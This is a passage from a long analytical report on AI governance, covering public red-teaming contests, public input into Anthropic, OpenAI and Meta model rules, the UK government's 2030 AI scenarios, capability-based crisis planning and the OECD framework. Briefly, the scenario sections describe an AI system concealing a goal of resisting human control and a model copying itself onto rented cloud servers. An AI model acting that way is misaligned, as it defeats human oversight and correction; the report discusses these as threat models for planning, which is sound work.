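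Part of their argument is that red-teaming can prove that a fault exists but not that a model has none, because a team that finds nothing may have been unskilled, short of time or looking for the wrong thing. In the Gray Swan contest, for example, participants defeated all 13 models, but it took a quarter of a million attempts. A shorter contest might have left some of the models looking secure.

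Practitioners largely agree. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024), which draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, includes the lesson that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". The results can still help a buyer choose between two agents without assuming that either is safe. CAISI found that the number of successful attacks differed sharply across the 13 models, and that more capable models were not always more secure.

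The other criticism is about power. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, warned in 2023 that red-teaming could not replace other forms of accountability. It later published a fuller study with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask who gets to define a problem, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

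At DEF CON in 2023, companies used the public mostly as a resource. Participants gave them thousands of conversations and got an afternoon's education in return, but had no say in the companies' decisions. *Experimental Publics*, a paper from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes instrumental feedback, which developers can use to repair a product, from deliberative feedback. Most public red-teaming events have collected the instrumental kind. Singapore's workshops came closest to deliberation, because experts discussed what counted as a harm before anyone looked for examples.

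Timing also limits participants' influence. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, one of the study's two main conclusions is that red-teaming can do more for a system still in development than for one already built. This is also the argument for upstream engagement. Apart from a few research models, the DEF CON participants attacked systems that companies had largely finished, and none of the 21 tasks let them object to a product's purpose.

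Kennedy and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Companies employ most of the people who can do this work at scale, and an in-house team tends to use the company's own list of harms and may not be diverse enough to notice what is missing from it. A public body can recruit from a whole country and can also help small firms that build on other companies' models and cannot afford a red team. Kennedy and colleagues add that a public partner helps civil society keep its power to set the agenda. Their cases support the claim about recruitment better than the one about the agenda, since NIST wrote the tasks for its exercise.

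There is good evidence that outsiders notice things specialists miss. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that specialists' idea of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. It praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing Jim Crow laws. Oklahoma had recently restricted what schools could teach about race, and Moreno expected students to take their questions to chatbots instead.

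Noticing that omission and seeing why it mattered took knowledge of the area and its politics. But Moreno probably couldn't have scored a point for it. In the political history task, participants had to elicit false information that a judge could check on Wikipedia, and a flattering answer that leaves out the worst part may contain no false statements.

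## Public input to model rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public what rules their chatbots should follow, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics or when it should refuse a request. The people who attacked chatbots at DEF CON, by contrast, tested them against rules that others had written. Anthropic calls its written rules a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Anthropic went furthest in 2023, when it had about a thousand Americans supply the principles for a constitution and then trained a model on it.

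### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through a method called Constitutional AI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic's staff wrote a list of principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model then judged which of two possible answers fitted a principle better, and Anthropic used those judgements in training. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on Anthropic's experiment with public input, acknowledged that choosing the principles in this way gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values.

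Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that tests ways for the public to shape AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team could not match them by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

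The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT. But knowing of a product is a much lower bar than having talked about it in the past month, so the filter probably excluded many people who take little interest in AI but will be affected by it.

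Participants saw the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it judged duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

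The team then looked for statements that people with different outlooks could accept. Software placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and divided them into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To score a statement, the team multiplied the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.38, even though about 76% of all participants supported it. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other supported would score 0.77.

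The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The length of that constitution therefore determined how much agreement a public principle needed, which was a score of about 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, sees promise in the method but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a statement that either group strongly dislikes will fail. But it protects only groups large enough to form a cluster. If 30 deaf participants all rejected a statement that everyone else liked, their votes would hardly change its score.

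The scoring also removed the main disagreements. Participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good or individual rights first, and neither view entered the constitution. In Stirling's terms, the process closed the question down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, a task they think needs much more human input.

### What the public's model did differently

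Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own, and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the random seeds.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

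The models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the other scored 72.4% and 85.2%. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ benchmark, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. Anthropic reports especially large reductions in bias for disability and physical appearance.

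Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe it as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

Some differences in the models' behaviour matched differences in their principles. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

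The bias result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model for each constitution, and nobody directly measured how well either model followed its principles. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. The experiment is better evidence that a company can train a capable model on public principles than that the model will follow them.

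In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the experiment. This was only one principle, but it is a clear case of public input changing what a company released.

### OpenAI's grants and rankings

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a program of ten $100,000 grants for teams to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave, within the law. OpenAI said it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least at that stage. It was also working with the Collective Intelligence Project on public meetings about AI, which *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) calls "alignment assemblies".

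OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February 2025 update to the company's rules for its models, which drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August the company published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI showed each of these participants between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec or writing general rules. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy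 theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' preferences for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

OpenAI tried both an automated method and a researcher who read the responses to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept.

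OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives examples of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party it concerns. Many participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the danger of large-scale individual targeting. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

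OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. The participants had judged single conversations, without considering what might happen if a campaign held millions of them. But the British persuasion experiments found that such tailoring added very little persuasive effect, so the danger is open to debate. Participants had no chance to debate it, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

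In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released participants' criteria for good answers to a set of prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the data. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt and, Hitzig and colleagues warn, often reflects the dominant views.

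In a follow-up with 982 people, the short version matched the crowd's overall ranking of answers in 76% of comparisons and the full version in 75%. The test measured how well each version predicted an average, so it could hardly detect whether the short version lost a minority's views, and a developer relying on these scores could miss such a loss.

### Meta's forums

Of the three companies, only Meta had participants discuss the questions with each other. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read background material, talk in online groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator, and ask experts questions. Stanford surveys them before and after, so the results reflect what people think after learning about a subject and hearing other views.

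Meta's first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI studies with the three AI forums that Meta lists.

| Study | People | Countries | Question or task | Known change to rules or products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | United States | Pick rules for a chatbot | A principle on disability rights |
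| OpenAI, August 2025 | about 1,000 | 19 countries | Rank answers to sensitive prompts | Changes to the Model Spec, including on political content |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide AI's engagement with users? | None named |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents personalise their help and interact with users? | None named |
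| Meta, November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How should AI agents be used, and where do users see most value? | None named |

Meta credits an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, with a direct role in its decision to add an automatic muting tool. As of March 2026, it had not publicly reported a comparable result from the AI forums. Meta says public input may take time to have an effect and may influence several decisions, which is plausible but makes the influence hard to check. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how best to use such input.

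The forums may also have changed what people thought of AI. Before the 2023 discussions, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact. Afterwards more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, a news report. People are supposed to change their minds when they deliberate, but the rise in approval is weak evidence that participants had become better informed, because Meta, which sells AI products, worked on the background material alongside Stanford and other outside experts.

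### When the public came in

All three companies started late by the standard of upstream engagement, because they asked the public about chatbots that already existed or agents they had already decided to build. Anthropic's participants, however, chose principles before the company trained the experimental model, so in that respect they were involved early.

None of the companies asked the public whether it should build a more powerful model, or how quickly. Anthropic took the chatbot as given when it invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Someone who wanted Anthropic to wait a year before training its next model could have typed that into Polis, but no training principle could have put it into effect. Similarly, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was sensible for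 a training experiment, but it meant the technical method limited what the public could ask for.

Meta's 2025 question about how people should use AI agents was broader, and participants could have answered that some uses were unacceptable. Its companion question, about where users see the most value, was closer to market research. Meta chooses the subjects itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they designed their studies, and says it chooses ones that are significant, difficult and broad.

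OpenAI came closest to answering the public because it published its reasons for rejecting some popular proposals, so outsiders can dispute those reasons. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* sets out the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. OpenAI partly met that standard, although participants could not appeal a rejection.

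OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules with higher authority. Its highest-authority rules include those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The public therefore has the most influence over rules that users can override.

### Choosing an answer and choosing a risk

A thousand people might decide whether a chatbot asked about universal basic income should present both sides or give a verdict. If they choose badly, the company can change the rule the next month, and until then users can ask for the other kind of answer.

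Suppose a company's testers estimate that releasing a new model would create a one in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year there would be none. The same model might help researchers develop medicines that save more than 100 lives a year. People could reasonably disagree about whether to release it. People who never use the model would also bear the risk, and no later change to the rules could undo an epidemic.

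A vote on general principles would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Nearly everyone would agree that AI should not help terrorists make biological weapons, but the company would not learn whether a one in 10,000 chance of this was low enough or it had to be one in a million. Any estimate of that chance would also be uncertain. A citizens' panel could consider the question if it had time, access to experts who disagreed with each other, and the power to say no. The panel would need the experts to estimate the risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it other people should accept.

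Companies currently set their own risk thresholds. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI deals with risks from frontier capabilities in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's public input studies fed into the Model Spec, so the company can adopt methods of public engagement without using them in its decisions about catastrophic risk.

The same gap exists at Anthropic. The thousand Americans helped choose how a chatbot should behave, but had no say in the company's decision to build AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and describes the company's decision to build it anyway as "a calculated bet on our part".

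### The charge of participation-washing

Critics call consultation "participation-washing" when it makes an organisation's decisions look democratic but leaves the organisation in control of them. The companies have a serious defence. Deliberation is slow. Meta held its first AI forum in October 2023, and Stanford published the results six months later. Training is also difficult, and Anthropic's team doubted that it could have used Constitutional AI without close help from the method's developers. A thousand participants cannot represent the world, and no single set of rules will suit every country. Some public input may still be better than none, and the disability principle in Claude 3 is evidence for that.

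These are good reasons to start small, but they don't explain why the companies consult only about how a model behaves. Speed, for example, is less of a problem for questions that don't change with every release. A panel could spend six months deciding what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, and testers could then apply its answer to several models. Global representation is harder, because an epidemic would cross borders and a national panel could not consent on behalf of other countries, but neither can a company that sets the level alone.

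Some input may also be worse than none. Huang and colleagues warned that their method did not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from the need for public input on them. If a company cites a survey about chatbot behaviour when people ask who approved its plans, the survey may make it less accountable.

How well the charge fits depends on what each company claims. Anthropic called its work "very preliminary", and the paper avoided claiming to speak for the American public, so the charge is weak there, especially as the experiment changed a product. OpenAI also described its 2025 study as an early experiment and listed its faults. By March 2026, however, it was presenting collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That claim is too strong for a study in which a thousand people rank answers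 that OpenAI has selected and OpenAI decides what to do with the results.

Of the three companies, Meta is the most open to criticism. Its forums offer the best conditions for discussion, and Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, hoped that other companies and governments would benefit from the published results. But after three forums on AI, Meta had not named a product decision that changed because of them.

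### The rulebooks in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models, but mentions no public process. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named outside reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen. For later versions, Anthropic expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

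This process was less inclusive than the one in 2023. The new format may be part of the reason, since a crowd can vote on short principles more easily than it can write a long, reasoned document. But members of the public could still comment on a draft or deliberate about its most disputed passages. According to an article in Lawfare, the constitution's importance will depend partly on which outsiders help to shape it.

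OpenAI gives the public a more visible role. It says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, including feedback from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". People outside the company can comment but have no vote. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that some decisions should not depend on a company's rulebook. Its example is the American military's reported use of Claude to help identify targets in Iran. The article credits Anthropic with resisting the government, but holds that "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics" should decide whether AI may be used this way. Wider consultation on Claude's constitution would not meet this objection, because Anthropic would still decide what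 to ask and whether to follow the answer.

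## The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios dealt with questions that companies had not asked when they consulted the public about chatbot rules: how fast AI should advance, who should control it, and what should happen to people whose jobs it takes. The office was applying foresight, one of the three capacities in Guston's account of anticipatory governance, directly to frontier AI.

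The office worked quickly so the scenarios could inform the Bletchley summit, and published short versions in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but was not public until April 2025. In June 2026 the office issued a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), made with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

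### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. In this method, people break a problem into factors, list the values each factor could take, and check which values can occur together.

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The office listed 27 things that nobody could predict about AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It then described two extremes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations. On access, for example, either large technology companies control the leading models, or start-ups and open-source developers compete with them.

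Next, the office compared every extreme with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the experts decided that people would never make wide use of unsafe AI, because they would not trust it. Ruling out that pair removes eight combinations, since the other three uncertainties can still go either way, and leaves 24. Suppose they also decided that countries could not cooperate closely while anyone could get hold of the leading models. That pair occurs in eight combinations too, but two of them have already gone, so 18 remain. The office's own checks left 13, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough:

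- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open-source developers release very capable agents, which cause accidents and help attackers.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology companies' specialised systems replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many groups run moderately capable systems, and tools made for crime multiply.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** a system becomes so general that nobody can test it for all its uses.
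- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slow and investors lose interest.

Outsiders can dispute each elimination, which is an advantage of this method, but the checks depend on what the experts expect. In 2023 the experts thought that wide use was most consistent with safe systems, so the invented example rules out wide use of unsafe ones. Yet the 2026 set includes Take-Off, a scenario in which people widely use a very unsafe system. The system hides its goals, and rivalry between countries leads people to dismiss the warning signs. A check based on the assumption that people can recognise unsafe AI would have eliminated this scenario, which is one of the most dangerous.

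### No likelihoods and no British response

The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario was. In 2023, the experts it consulted predicted that the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. The office argues that officials cannot resolve uncertainty this deep by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This is Stirling's distinction between uncertainty and risk. Leaving out the likelihoods also makes it harder for a department to prepare only for the most likely future.

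The office still makes some judgements of likelihood. In its 2026 findings, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030. In Open Frontier, one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so readers who accept this finding have a reason to consider that scenario less likely.

The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy to each one and see how it performs. For example, a department might plan to use income tax to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, where AI mostly replaces junior staff, the scheme could probably meet demand. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and income tax revenue falls while demand for retraining rises. The department might then look for funding that doesn't depend on wages.

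Most of the experts in 2023 thought that governments would have to act to control the risks, so the office left out futures that went mostly well without such action. This makes sense for testing policies, but it makes the scenarios too pessimistic to use as a forecast. The office called it implausible that the British government would do nothing before 2030.

In 2026 the government added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance. This scenario only loosely follows the rule against including British action, because it depends on safety standards agreed among allies that include the Five Eyes intelligence partners, of which Britain is one.

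### Thirty-two members of the public

For the 2023 set, the office commissioned a research company, Thinks, to hold workshops with 32 members of the public in three places. Each person attended one workshop in person and one online. Participants ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, discussed the opportunities and dangers in each scenario, and considered who should do what about them.

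The participants agreed that safety came first and should never be sacrificed for greater capability. They considered government and regulators responsible for ensuring it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios emphasised risks, which probably made dangers easier to imagine than benefits. However, participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

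In Unpredictable Advanced AI, terrorists use open-source models to work on biological weapons while scientists use the same models to make medical discoveries. One participant thought that terrorism could kill more people than the discoveries would save, and wanted "something a lot safer and maybe not something everyone can access". The participant was judging how much catastrophic risk to accept in return for a benefit, and whether developers should release powerful models openly.

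The participants responded to futures that experts had already written. They had no part in choosing the uncertainties or voting on the scenarios. The office widened "constraints" to include laws and regulations so that participants could discuss them. It also admitted that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been, and the experts agreed that policy on AI safety would need large-scale public deliberation. The office published the full report so late that outsiders had to wait more than a year to read what the 32 people had said.

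The larger exercise did not follow in 2026. The new report credits 13 government bodies and 16 named outside experts, including people from Google DeepMind and IBM, and describes no public workshops. It suggests that officials discuss how citizens and people in other countries would interpret the scenarios and whether they would prefer a different future, but this discussion does not require consulting either group.

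### What changed in 2026

The office rewrote the scenarios mainly because AI had improved so much. It cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The length of software tasks that leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

In 2023, the low end of the capability range was AI that only responds to requests, under human oversight. Half of the original 32 combinations assumed this, and AI agents had surpassed it within three years. In the 2026 set, even the lowest capability score means AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

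After comments from reviewers, the office also made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. A high score is good on security but bad on displacement.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
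| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little independence, and it adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best ones, which makes AI cheap and helps attackers as well as businesses.

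In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues, and AI can do most of what a person working remotely can do. The two scenarios differ because of how people and institutions use it. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, while firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and much of the profit leaves Britain. This pair is probably the most useful part of the new set, because it shows officials what they could influence even if they cannot affect how capable AI becomes.

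Take-Off follows the third trajectory. AI research speeds itself up, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost every mental task. The United States controls access to them, with China close behind. During training, the leading system picked up a goal of resisting human control, which it conceals. People still approve important decisions in name, but they almost always accept AI recommendations they struggle to understand. In 2023 the office treated an explosion of self-improving AI as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030.

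An annex explains why the office changed some scores. The office raised adoption in the jobs scenario from 3 to 5, because AI could not displace workers on that scale unless most firms used it. The 2023 checks had therefore failed to exclude a combination that the office later found hard to believe. The office also cut the safety score for the last scenario from 4 to 1 when it merged the themes of Unpredictable Advanced AI into that scenario. The scores remain rough judgements, and the score for access in Slow Burn is 3 in the main text but 2 in the annex.

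### The "socio-technical challenge"

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science called AI safety a "socio-technical challenge that cannot be resolved with technical interventions alone". This view, similar to Lazar and Nelson's, had some influence on the first set of scenarios. Four of the five uncertainties went beyond what AI could do, covering ownership, public trust and whose values a model should follow. One of the 27 original uncertainties was how far the public would help to shape the use of AI, and the full report mentioned a framework for responsible innovation as a possible guide. The view had less influence on whose knowledge the office used, and the office acknowledged in its October paper that more behavioural and social science would have complemented the work.

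For the 2026 scenarios, the office renamed the "safety" scale "security" and changed what it measured. The 2023 scenarios defined a safe future partly as one where models followed "a widely accepted set of societal values". The 2026 scenarios define a secure future as one where AI systems "act as intended", and the office defines alignment by what the systems' operators intend. A system that helps an authoritarian government identify dissidents would fail the 2023 test if most people objected, but could pass the 2026 test.

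The new list of uncertainties about security also omits bias, which the 2023 report considered alongside alignment. The office says it changed the title to describe the contents more clearly. The change resembles the earlier renaming of AISI, which worked on the new scenarios, but the office does not connect the two.

The office also dropped public involvement as an uncertainty, though it kept public sentiment. In the 2026 scenarios, people trust AI, depend on it, refuse to use it or protest against it, but they don't help decide what it is for. The office describes its framing as deliberately "techno-political" and says the six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on effects on society. It advises departments to work out for themselves what the scenarios would mean for issues such as loneliness, inequality and job quality.

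### A health department tries the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. It gives one detailed example, the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the newer framework to look for weaknesses in its strategies.

The department first assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question for health policy was how Britain would use and benefit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. It therefore chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It then asked what each would mean for hospitals, social care, staff, patients and equality. It checked and revised the results with the help of interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and others.

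The office had declined to say which scenarios were more likely, but the department still had to choose which ones to spend time on. It set aside both scenarios in which progress slows, so it could not explore what would happen if it invested heavily in AI that then disappointed. The case study lists patients' experience as one of the subjects, but its list of people interviewed does not include patients.

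A department responsible for a public service used foresight about frontier AI in its planning, which is good evidence of a shared method. The evidence of shared decisions is weaker, because the case study doesn't include a policy that the department changed as a result.

### What a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the scenarios for describing possible worlds without working out what the government would have to do in them. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power that agency would have to make the cloud company shut the servers down.

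The criticism is slightly harsh, since the office tells departments how to find actions that work in several scenarios. But each department does this for its own policies, and a model running out of human control on rented servers would concern several departments at once.

Mengesha and colleagues are equally critical of planning based on likelihood. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. The government's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from advanced AI.

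Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. A "capability" here is something a government can do, such as cutting off access to a deployed model, rather than something the model can do. The researchers listed 65 capabilities. They also collected crisis scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to make the scenarios more varied, whereas the Government Office for Science had used its combinations to reduce the number of scenarios.

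They then rate each government capability in each scenario by asking whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. If an order to cut off a model met those conditions in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 50%. A stricter rule counts only capabilities that score 3 for effectiveness.

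In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before its ministers agree how much risk to accept. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models was decisive in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a government lacking any one of those 12 might fail.

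These results only illustrate the method. The researchers rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each no more than twice, and did the rating themselves because they had no panel of experts. They also assumed a generally competent government rather than checking what Britain can actually do. Rating the full list would take thousands of judgements.

The choice of scenarios matters too. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security derived a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list leaned heavily towards that threat. These scenarios continued to shape American planning long after the threats had changed. The British office has at least revised its set after three years. Mengesha and colleagues favour crises with a clear beginning or tangible harm, so their list is of little use for planning for the gradual loss of entry-level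 jobs, which the British scenarios cover at length.

Mengesha and colleagues see their method as a supplement to such scenarios. In a rough first comparison, they found that each of their crises could happen in at least two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, though most fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. They suggest adding AI crises to Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested 23 of the government's capabilities for responding to emergencies. The Cabinet Office led that assessment with help from the Government Office for Science, but Mengesha and colleagues say no public body is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of all departments together.

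## The OECD's anticipatory governance framework applied to AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, advises governments. It cannot regulate AI, but the European Union, the United States and the United Nations have all used its definition of an AI system. In 2024 it published a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies, and in February 2025 its staff applied the framework to AI. A year later, two legal researchers argued against governing AI by anticipation, but they meant something different by the term.

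### Five elements

The OECD took much of its approach from science and technology studies (STS). An early version appeared in the OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023), which cites Guston, discusses the Collingridge dilemma and recommends engaging the public "upstream". The paper argues that predicting a technology's path is very hard or even impossible, but that governments still need to explore the paths it might take.

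The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, listed AI instruments under each:

| Element | What governments should do | AI instruments listed |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Agree on values and build them into the technology | OECD AI Principles; a catalogue of tools for applying them |
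| Strategic intelligence | Look for early signs and explore possible futures | AI Incidents Monitor; Expert Group on AI Futures |
| Stakeholder engagement | Inform, consult and work with those concerned | Blogs; public consultations; networks of officials and experts |
| Agile regulation | Use rules that can change with the technology | Regulatory sandboxes; technical standards; guidelines for responsible business |
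| International co-operation | Make national systems work together | UN advisory body on AI; G7 code of conduct; AI summits |

Three of the elements match dimensions of responsible innovation: strategic intelligence is a form of anticipation, engagement is a form of inclusion, and agile regulation is a form of responsiveness. Reflexivity is harder to find, because the guiding values are mostly ones that governments have already agreed on, and the framework covers applying them more than questioning them.

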